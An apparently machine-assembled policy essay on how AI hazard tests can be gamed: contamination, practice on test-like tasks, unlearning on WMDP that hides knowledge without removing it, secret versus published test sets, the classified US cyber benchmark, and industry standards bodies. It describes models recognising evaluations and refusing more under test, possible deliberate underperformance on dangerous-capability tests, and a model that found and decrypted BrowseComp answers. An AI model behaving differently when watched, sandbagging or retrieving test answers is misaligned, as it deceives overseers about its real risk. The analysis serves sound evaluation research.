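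Even a developer with no wish to cheat will tend to lower a model's hazard score by more than it lowers the real danger. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score. The scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. Half of their variance reflects real differences in danger, and the other half comes from quirks that affect only this test. The chosen version will score about 12 points below the average, but its real danger will be only about 6 points lower. If real differences made up a tenth of the variance, its danger would be only about 1 point lower.

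A known test can become a poor measure of the hazard in four ways. Test questions can get into the training data, developers can train on similar tasks, they can remove only the knowledge that the test covers, and a model can recognise that it is being tested. The same can happen with a developer's private tests, since the developer knows them well. But a shared test attracts more optimization, because every developer aims at the same questions and other people publish papers, datasets and training methods based on them.

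### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on the shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, reviews how it happens. Developers may collect a test along with the rest of the web, or they may collect paraphrases of it, which a search for exact matches will miss, or datasets that other people built from it. Scores can also leak information, because a team that checks many versions of a model against one test learns which changes help without reading a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, notes that contamination has been documented across widely used tests.

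Contamination raises test scores. A model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 55%. If its training data included the answers to a fifth of the questions, it would score about 64%. The model would be hardly more dangerous, because it would have learned only a few published answers.

Contamination that inflates an older model's hazard score can make a dangerous new model look safe by comparison. If contamination had raised the older model's score from 55% to 64%, a new model with an uncontaminated score of 62% would pass the comparison despite being more capable. A developer could also dismiss a real increase as contamination, and outsiders who can't inspect the training data would struggle to prove otherwise.

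### Practice on similar tasks

Developers can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions, for example by adding exam-style questions to the training data or choosing the data that most improves benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

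One study compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

To adjust for practice, the researchers gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap of about half a point on each test was not statistically significant. The researchers also recreated the gap by giving the extra training only to copies of the older models, which then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. Training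 both groups removed the difference again.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, the newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to produce it. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. They were apparently better at multiple-choice exams without knowing more. All these models are now old, and current ones have probably had so much training on this format that it no longer gives some an advantage over others. Newer kinds of test, such as simulated networks, could still favour the models trained most on similar tasks.

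Training a model on test-like tasks also raises its hazard scores, but whether the model becomes more dangerous depends on what it learns. Training on multiple-choice questions could raise its score on a chemical weapons quiz without making it more useful to an attacker. Training it to break into simulated networks could raise its score and also help it break into real ones. A developer that wanted a low score could skip such training, but an attacker with a copy of the model could then do it.

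This makes the researchers' adjustment attractive as a form of elicitation. On a knowledge test, testers following a common procedure could first give every model the same harmless multiple-choice practice, so that none scored low only because it lacked training on the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the practice questions don't need to closely resemble the test. The adjustment suits cyber ranges less well, because the practice would teach the dangerous skill and the tester would measure a different model from the one the developer plans to release. Outside testers would also need permission to train the developer's model.

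### WMDP as both measure and target

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) puts the current number at 3,668. To avoid helping attackers, the question writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the truly dangerous material or is close to it. Li, Pan and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to use what it knows.

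Li, Pan and colleagues also wanted other researchers to lower models' WMDP scores through machine unlearning, which means retraining a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. WMDP comes with documents that represent the knowledge to remove, and researchers measure success by how far the score falls. The method published with the test cut the biology score of a small open model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

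The researchers had some evidence that the danger had fallen too. While writing the test, they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Scores on these fell about as much as scores on the public questions, so the method had done more than suppress the published answers. An automated attack also failed to extract the knowledge, though the researchers tried it on only one question from each of two subjects.

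Later studies found that much of the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tested, provided that the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. On a four-option test, that figure somewhat overstates the knowledge recovered, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. A model that originally scored 60% would score about 53% after recovery, which restores roughly 79% of its margin over guessing.

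The problem persists with newer methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined twelve of them. On the open model Llama-3.1-8B, a model treated with RMU, a leading method also from the WMDP team, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, and one treated with a refinement of RMU regained 30. Three other methods appeared to resist recovery, but they had caused the model's general abilities to collapse.

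Unlearning therefore reduces the test score much more than it reduces the danger from a determined attacker. It may still protect against casual misuse, since someone who only types questions into a chatbot might never reach the hidden knowledge. The protection is weakest for open-weight models and stolen ones, which attackers can modify as they like.

Some of WMDP's questions also allow scores to fall without any loss of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that knew no biology but used this strategy would drop to 25% if it guessed at random instead. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

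The documents supplied with WMDP also match its questions imperfectly. *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers share even one longer keyword with the documents, and many of those matches are coincidental. A method that removed exactly what the documents contain should leave the model able to answer many of the cybersecurity questions. If the model's score on them falls to the level of guessing anyway, the method has probably damaged something broader, such as the model's general knowledge of computing.

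The best evidence that developers can lower both the score and the danger comes from filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and the filtering withstood more than ten times as much effort to restore the knowledge as earlier safeguards had. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The filter's keywords also came from WMDP's own documents, so the filter and the test may both miss a hazard that those documents omit.

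Researchers still use WMDP in both roles. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used WMDP's documents as the material to remove and its questions to measure the removal. A shared benchmark makes unlearning methods easy to compare, but it also favours whichever method best fits its particular documents and questions. None of these studies shows that a developer has used unlearning to pass its own hazard assessment, but a legal threshold on a published test would give developers a reason to do so.

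### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that involved UK AISI, measured it in twelve models. The researchers showed each model transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. These figures are probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

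Models also seem to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could tell the two apart from the internal activity of all six models it studied. This doesn't show that the distinction affects the models' answers.

Developers' own 2026 reports are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an automated audit, the model commented about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 that it was in a test. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to a change in how the model reasons about tests. Counting such comments can also miss awareness that a model doesn't express.

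An outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same paper cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do.

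A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score without changing how dangerous it is. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 80% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, it will refuse 93.5% of harmful requests in testing but only 81.5% in real use. Harmful requests would then succeed nearly three times as often in real use as in the test. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may act more recklessly than it otherwise would, as some apparently did in the 2026 cyber incidents.

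Tests of what a model can do are less distorted by the model recognising the test than tests of how it chooses to behave, since a model that recognises a capability test may just try its best. It may also cheat, which raises the score. *EvalDetectBench* cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a well-known test of web research. In principle, a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make it look safer than it is.

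A widely used test is likely to be easier for models to recognise, because more of it ends up in training data. People quote its questions, publish transcripts of models taking it and write papers about its format. A model can learn to recognise the test's style from these even if the developer has removed every question from the training data. Tests that reuse one simulated network also repeat its invented company names, file layouts and instructions. If every developer used the same network, every later model could learn to recognise it from the same details.

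No one has yet measured how much a test's wide use contributes. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues built their software to score individual tests as well as models, so an evaluator could use it to compare a long-established test with an unpublished one of the same kind. They recommend reporting these scores next to safety results. A common procedure could require this no matter which test a developer used.

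### Why older tests survived years of reuse

Research from before large language models is more reassuring. For years, researchers had compared image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built a new test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs ranked in nearly the same order. The researchers thought the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that years of reusing the original test had misled the field.

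Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. Entrants can submit many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a hidden part. The two sets of scores mostly agreed. Repeated scoring on one test seems to do less harm than Goodhart's law might suggest, at least when entrants can't see the answers.

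These results apply best to hazard tests that regulators use only to rank models. A regulator with a fixed threshold needs accurate scores. If a test understated every model's hazard score by 12 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a model with a true score of 55 would score 43 and pass under a threshold of 45.

Hazard tests also create different incentives from ImageNet and Kaggle, where people could usually get a high score by building a better program. A developer that wants a low hazard score also wants to sell a model that is good at biology and programming, and actually removing hazardous knowledge can make the model worse at both. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the refined version of RMU reduced accuracy by 54% on WMDP's hazardous questions and by 49% on ordinary questions in related subjects. A developer might therefore lose fewer customers by hiding the knowledge than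 by removing it.

The older programs also had fewer ways to exploit a test. Image classifiers learned from a separate set of labelled photographs rather than from web text that includes discussion of the test, and they could not recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response. Keeping hazard questions secret would restore some of those conditions.

Someone could repeat the ImageNet experiment on WMDP by having new experts write fresh questions on the same topics. The 122 withheld questions were a small version of this, and the unlearned models did as badly on them as on the public ones, so WMDP passed by the ImageNet study's standard. But other researchers later recovered most of the accuracy that such unlearning methods had removed. Testers can use fresh questions to detect that a model has learned a particular set of answers, but not to distinguish a model that has lost dangerous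 knowledge from one that merely fails to show it.

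## Secret and published test sets

If testers keep their questions secret, developers will find it harder to optimize for the test, but fewer people will be able to check whether the test is any good. Testers can choose how much to disclose and to whom, and they can decide this separately for the questions, the scoring method and the threshold.

### Five degrees of openness

| Option | Who can check that the test is valid | Who can train on the items | What leaks at each use |
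|---|---|---|---|
| Fully published | Anyone | Anyone | Nothing that wasn't already public |
| Published method, items hidden by the test's owner | Anyone can check the method, only the owner the items | The owner, and anyone who sees the items during testing | Scores, and the items themselves if the model runs on its developer's computers |
| Items held by a third party | The third party and reviewers it admits | The third party, and any developer it gives access | The same as above |
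| Classified | Officials and reviewers with security clearance | Those people, and a developer that hosts the test | Whatever result the government shares, and the items if the developer hosts the test |
| Fresh items for each use | Anyone, once the items have been used and published | Nobody before the test, though anyone can practise on old items | The used items, and the pattern they follow |

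Testers gain from publishing their questions because other researchers can find flaws in them. O'Brien and colleagues had the questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test described earlier, so they could discover that the longest answer was often correct. If the questions had been secret, only the people who wrote them could have noticed this.

When testers publish their method but keep the questions secret, outsiders can judge whether the topics and scoring suit the threat, but they still have to trust that the questions are sound. Secrecy also does not restrain a developer that owns the test, which is the main reason to let a third party hold the questions.

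A third party can lose the secrecy of its test questions in a single session. If it sends them to a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer's logs may record all of them. The developer could then prepare its next model for the test while its competitors could not, which would inflate or deflate that model's score and make later comparisons between companies unfair. To prevent this, the tester has to run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

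Using new items for each test avoids most of these problems. A program could generate a new simulated network for every cyber test, with different company names, machines and flaws, and the tester could publish each network afterwards for others to inspect. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, and those in the rebuilt ImageNet test were probably harder. A regulator with a fixed threshold would therefore have to run some older models on each new set to measure the change in difficulty.

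### How a hidden test wears out

A developer can learn a little about hidden test items from every score, even if nobody sees the items. Suppose a developer gets scores for k versions of its model on a test with n items. If it fixes all k versions in advance, the largest error among the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If it chooses each version after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). For 400 items and 100 versions, these formulas give about 0.11 and 0.5. Both formulas leave out constants, so the ratio between the results is more informative than either number.

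The first formula grows slowly because a large error on any one version is very unlikely. Testing 100 versions multiplies that small chance by 100, but a slightly wider margin of error compensates for this. This reasoning fails once a developer uses earlier scores to design the next version, because that version is then partly fitted to the hidden items.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to raise a score on a secret test by submitting answers many times. If someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 400 yes-or-no questions, each set will score about 50%, and the luckiest about 56%. They can then reverse every set that scored below half and answer each question by majority vote of the 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 65% on this test but 50% on any other, because they contain no knowledge of the subject. A developer that wants a low hazard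 score could do something similar by combining small changes to a model that each happened to lower its score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reveals less to entrants about their scores. The tester records the best score so far and updates it only when a new version beats it by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again and learns nothing from a small lucky gain. If the margin is 5 points, the record can change at most 20 times, so an entrant sees few different results. The error in the best score then grows roughly as the cube root of log(kn)/n, again ignoring constants. With 400 items and 100 attempts, that is about 0.30, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary formula. With 10,000 attempts it is 0.34, while the ordinary formula gives 5, which is no guarantee for a score between 0 and 1. For a hazard test, the tester would record the lowest score instead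 of the highest.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, uses two sets of items. The developer can use one freely, and the tester hides the other. For each version of the developer's program, the tester compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the tester reports the score on the open set, which tells the developer almost nothing new about the hidden one. If they disagree, the tester reports the hidden score with random noise added. After a certain number of disagreements, the tester has to replace the hidden set. Dwork and colleagues tried this on random data, where no program could truly do better than 50%. A hidden set reused in the usual way gave an accuracy of about 63%, and the reusable holdout gave about 50%.

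A regulator that needs only a pass or a fail could more simply answer "fail" until a version passes, and then stop. The developer knows in advance that every answer before the pass will be "fail", so those answers give it no information for designing the next version, and the error grows only as √(log k / n). The developer could still pass by luck after many attempts, so the regulator would also have to limit the number of attempts.

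All these methods also withhold information that an honest developer could use. A company that is told only "fail" doesn't know which ability caused the problem or whether its new safeguard helped. The formulas describe the worst case, and the Kaggle contests discussed earlier showed much less damage from repeated scoring. A tester might therefore give detailed results on an open test set and reveal very little about the hidden set that determines the decision.

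### What leaked from BrowseComp and FrontierMath

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that take long web searches to answer. OpenAI encrypted the questions and answers to keep them out of training data, but the means of decrypting them were public. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, after a long unsuccessful search, guessed that its question came from a test, worked out which one, found the decryption code and recovered the answer. The model used about 40 million tokens on that question, 38 times the median for a question.

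Anthropic found two such cases, and nine more in which the model came across answers that had leaked onto the web. Correcting for all eleven changed the model's score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but the findings show that encryption with a public key stops only accidental copying. Anthropic also noticed that some shopping websites turn search queries into permanent pages, so agents taking the test had left traces that later agents could find. Any secret test could leak this way if the models taking it can search the open web.

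FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from specialists and kept private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the test and that its contract gave it access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

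The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score could have arisen without OpenAI training on the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two sets of problems were not the same. But outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained on them. To address this, Epoch AI set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A set that small can reveal only large discrepancies, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

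FrontierMath's problems were hidden from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but much less so from OpenAI, whose result attracted the most attention. A third party should therefore disclose who paid for a hazard test's items and who has seen them, even if it discloses nothing else.

### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

The United States has chosen to keep its main cyber test secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), was signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting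 other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

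The White House completed the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final version covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

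Such an environment, if the government controls it, could also protect the test. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" might instead mean using a model through a service that the company controls. In that case, the company could record the classified questions.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although these would be the easiest to test in secret. The NSA could download one after its release and run the benchmark on its own computers without revealing any questions. But it would learn of any danger too late to prevent the release.

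The rules around the test are now secret too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the exemptions the government cited for the framework covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

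The argument for hiding test questions doesn't apply to most of such a framework, because a developer can't train a model to pass a cyber test by learning how long the government keeps the model or how it chooses trusted partners. Some details of how the government stores models could help someone steal them, but the government could redact those details and publish the rest.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. This criticism largely holds. Three agencies formally share the work of building the benchmark, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the most advanced models.

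Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would select them and already employs them as contractors. They might be good at finding faulty questions but reluctant to say that the agency had set the threshold wrongly.

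A developer has little recourse if it thinks the benchmark is wrong. It can't refuse the designation, even though it can refuse to hand over its model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

This matters more because the designation has consequences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events came before the benchmark was due, so they show the government's power over releases but are not evidence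 about the quality of the test. In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had since "rejected or pulled back several models". Outsiders can't tell whether those models were dangerous or the government made a mistake.

The case for classifying the questions themselves is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5 that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A test of whether other models could find the same weaknesses would be very informative, but anyone who read it would learn where to look. The same is true of any task built on an unfixed software flaw.

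Publishing results is usually less risky than publishing questions. In June, Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that the government had told NIST's AI centre to stop releasing its findings. He supported the NSA's role but asked that the centre be allowed to publish where possible, since other researchers build on its work (Budd, 2026). A score can occasionally be sensitive, for example if attackers could use it to choose a freely available model, but that is a reason to delay particular results.

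### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

American bank regulators have debated the same choice for more than a decade. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and it uses the results to set how much capital each bank must hold. It has long published the scenario, but for years it kept secret the full models it used to estimate the losses.

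When the Fed revised its disclosure policy in 2019, it gave three reasons for not disclosing its models in full. Banks that knew the models could adjust their holdings to get better results without becoming safer. They might also all buy the assets for which the models projected low losses, and then suffer losses together. Finally, they might copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own ways of finding risks, creating what the Fed called a "model monoculture", in which every bank would overlook the same dangers.

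The Fed's fear of a monoculture adds to the case against a common AI test, particularly a published one. Banks had to take the Fed's test whether or not it was published, so the shared test alone did not create a monoculture. Publication would create one by making the official model easy to copy. Similarly, an AI developer that could download the regulator's cyber range might use it for internal testing and stop building its own. Keeping the range secret would preserve some variety, because developers would have to guess what a good test looks like.

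Under its 2019 policy, the Fed compromised by publishing fuller descriptions of its models, estimated loss rates for different groups of loans, and the losses its models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios. This showed banks how the models behaved without revealing every equation. The NSA could similarly publish its benchmark's scores for a few old open-weight models. If the benchmark ranked a weak model above one that is clearly better on every public cyber test, outsiders would have reason to suspect a fault in the benchmark. Scores from testing a handful of models once would reveal almost nothing about the questions.

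Banks still objected that they couldn't plan their capital around secret models or challenge errors in them, and that rules with such large consequences should go through public comment. Banking groups sued on these grounds in December 2024, a day after the Fed announced that it would revise the tests. In October 2025, the Fed's board proposed to publish the models in full and take public comments on the models and scenarios. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals, warning that they would make the test weaker and easier for banks to game.

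Research gives each side some support. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the Fed's 2013 and 2014 stress tests were almost perfectly correlated. Banks could therefore predict much of their result without seeing the Fed's models, so secrecy protected the test less than it appeared to. Part of the correlation probably arose because the banks' loans had changed little.

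On the other side, Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied an earlier stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies' regulator had published the test's model as part of its rules, so anyone could have examined it. Even so, the regulator never updated the model's parameters, and the test badly underestimated the companies' losses in the housing crash.

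The comparison with AI is limited because a bank can exploit a published model only by buying and selling real assets, which costs money and changes its risks, though not always for the better. An AI developer, however, can cheaply train a model on published questions and change only its answers. The Fed's models are more like the scoring method and threshold of an AI assessment than its questions, so the Fed's move towards openness supports publishing those two parts.

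The Fed's scenario is a better parallel to test questions. The Fed has traditionally released it early in the year and applied it to the loans that banks held at the end of the previous year, so banks could not rearrange those loans after seeing the scenario. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to submit a final version of its model before anyone generates the tasks. It could publish the tasks after the test if that were safe.

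### When the questions themselves are dangerous

Many biology questions are never safe to publish. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen covers the steps where people usually fail, so its questions would show an attacker which problems to solve, and the correct answers would solve some of them. WMDP avoided the most dangerous material for this reason and still had to withhold some of its biology questions.

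In biology, then, a public test can be less valid than a secret one, because the questions that measure the hazard most directly have to stay secret and the public ones measure only something near it. This reason for secrecy would remain even if every developer promised never to train on the test. It also lasts longer than in cybersecurity, where testers can often publish a task once the software flaw in it has been fixed. A biological weakness can't be patched in the same way, so a retired biology test may need as much protection as a current one.

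Generating new questions doesn't solve this problem either. A program that could generate unlimited realistic questions about making pathogens would be more dangerous than any single set of questions, and someone would have to guard both the program and its output.

Vetted outside reviewers are the obvious substitute for public scrutiny. Since 2012, a council of academic experts has reviewed how the Fed validates its models. Reviewers of a biology test could answer the questions themselves, look for clues that give away the answers, and judge whether a high score would mean a model could help an attacker.

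A small panel will probably miss some faults that a larger public would find. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault, while each of 200 outside researchers who use a public test has only a 2% chance. If they work independently, the panel will find the fault 67% of the time and the outside researchers 98% of the time. The panel may do worse if its members have similar training, which is likely in a field where few people have both the expertise and the clearance. But the 98% figure depends on 200 researchers using the test, and many published tests get far less attention.

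A regulator could make the panel more likely to find faults by changing some members each year, choosing people from different disciplines and paying them for each serious fault they find. It could also publish a harmless version of the secret test, with the same format and scoring but questions about ordinary laboratory work. Outsiders could then look for faults in the design, such as the correct answer usually being the longest, and the panel could check whether the secret test has them too. Finding faults in the dangerous subject matter would still depend on the panel.

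Reviewers can't decide for the public how much danger is acceptable. They can establish that a model scoring 60% gives useful help with a certain step, but whether to restrict every model above 60% is a decision about risk, and specialists have no special authority to make it. The regulator can usually publish the threshold and the general reasoning behind it without revealing any questions.

The public also needs to know whether the reviewers were free to object. Taylor argues that published methods and reproducible measurements keep tests independent of the institutions that run them. When the measurements must stay secret, a regulator can at least publish who the reviewers are, who pays them, what they were allowed to see and whether any disagreed with the verdict. If the agency that owns the test can suppress a reviewer's dissent, outsiders have no more reason to trust the review than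 the test.

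## How leading companies shape the standards they are tested against

The companies that build the most capable AI models also help write the methods for testing them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine organisations in which the company works on technical standards, though some deal with unrelated subjects such as secure logins. Critics warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his company's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. Even a company that sincerely tries to write a good standard can tilt it in its own favour.

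### Influence without bad faith

Developers hold the models and most of the test records. A committee setting the token budget for a cyber test has to ask them for data, and they have results only for the budgets they have tried. If they had all stopped at 10 million tokens, their data would not show the committee that some attacks succeed only at 50 million, which UK AISI found in its own tests.

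Leading companies also employ many of the experts. Suppose that 20 people are qualified to judge a test and 14 of them work for leading developers. A panel of five drawn at random from the 20 would have a majority of developer employees 87% of the time. These employees may agree on a method simply because they all learned it at work.

Whoever writes the first draft of a standard decides which options others discuss. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, drew up the classification of assessments described earlier. One type, the relative assessment, is reasonable but suits established developers best. A new company has no older model of its own to compare with, so it would have to get access to someone else's or use a more expensive method.

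Funding can skew the evidence by affecting which questions get studied, even when the funder doesn't interfere with the results. The Forum helped fund a biology trial about novices, though it had no authority over the trial's design. If companies funded only such trials, a committee would know much more about how models help novices than about how they help trained biologists.

Finally, a company may already have a tool that a standard could adopt. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold, and it has published its own perplexity scores over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text and equals 2 to the power H, where H is the average number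 of bits of surprise per token.

The way perplexity is measured could decide which models a rule covers. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 8 and its tokens average four characters. It needs 3 bits per token, or 0.75 per character. Model B has a perplexity of 10 and its tokens average five characters. It needs 3.32 bits per token, but only 0.66 per character. B predicts the same text better, yet a rule for models with a perplexity below 9 would cover A and miss B. A committee could fix this by measuring per character, but it would still have to choose the test text, and a model trained on similar text would score better. Outsiders might also struggle to check the result, because they would need the probability the model assigns to each token.

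Once many organisations have adopted a test, replacing it becomes difficult even if they all prefer another. Suppose a better test would cost each organisation $500,000 to introduce and save each $300,000 a year once everyone used it. If they all switched, each would recover its costs in 20 months. But an organisation that switched alone would no longer have results comparable with the others', and if that comparability were worth $400,000 a year to it, it would never recover the cost of switching. The company that supplied the original test has the least reason to switch, since it paid nothing to adopt that test and would have to pay for the new one.

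### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

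Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed it, according to a Chinese account of The Information's reporting (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

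Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) had committed OpenAI to a voluntary effort "with or without government support". OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

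The Authority would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought NIST's AI centre, which already does such testing, lacked the resources to keep up, but they had not settled how to divide the work.

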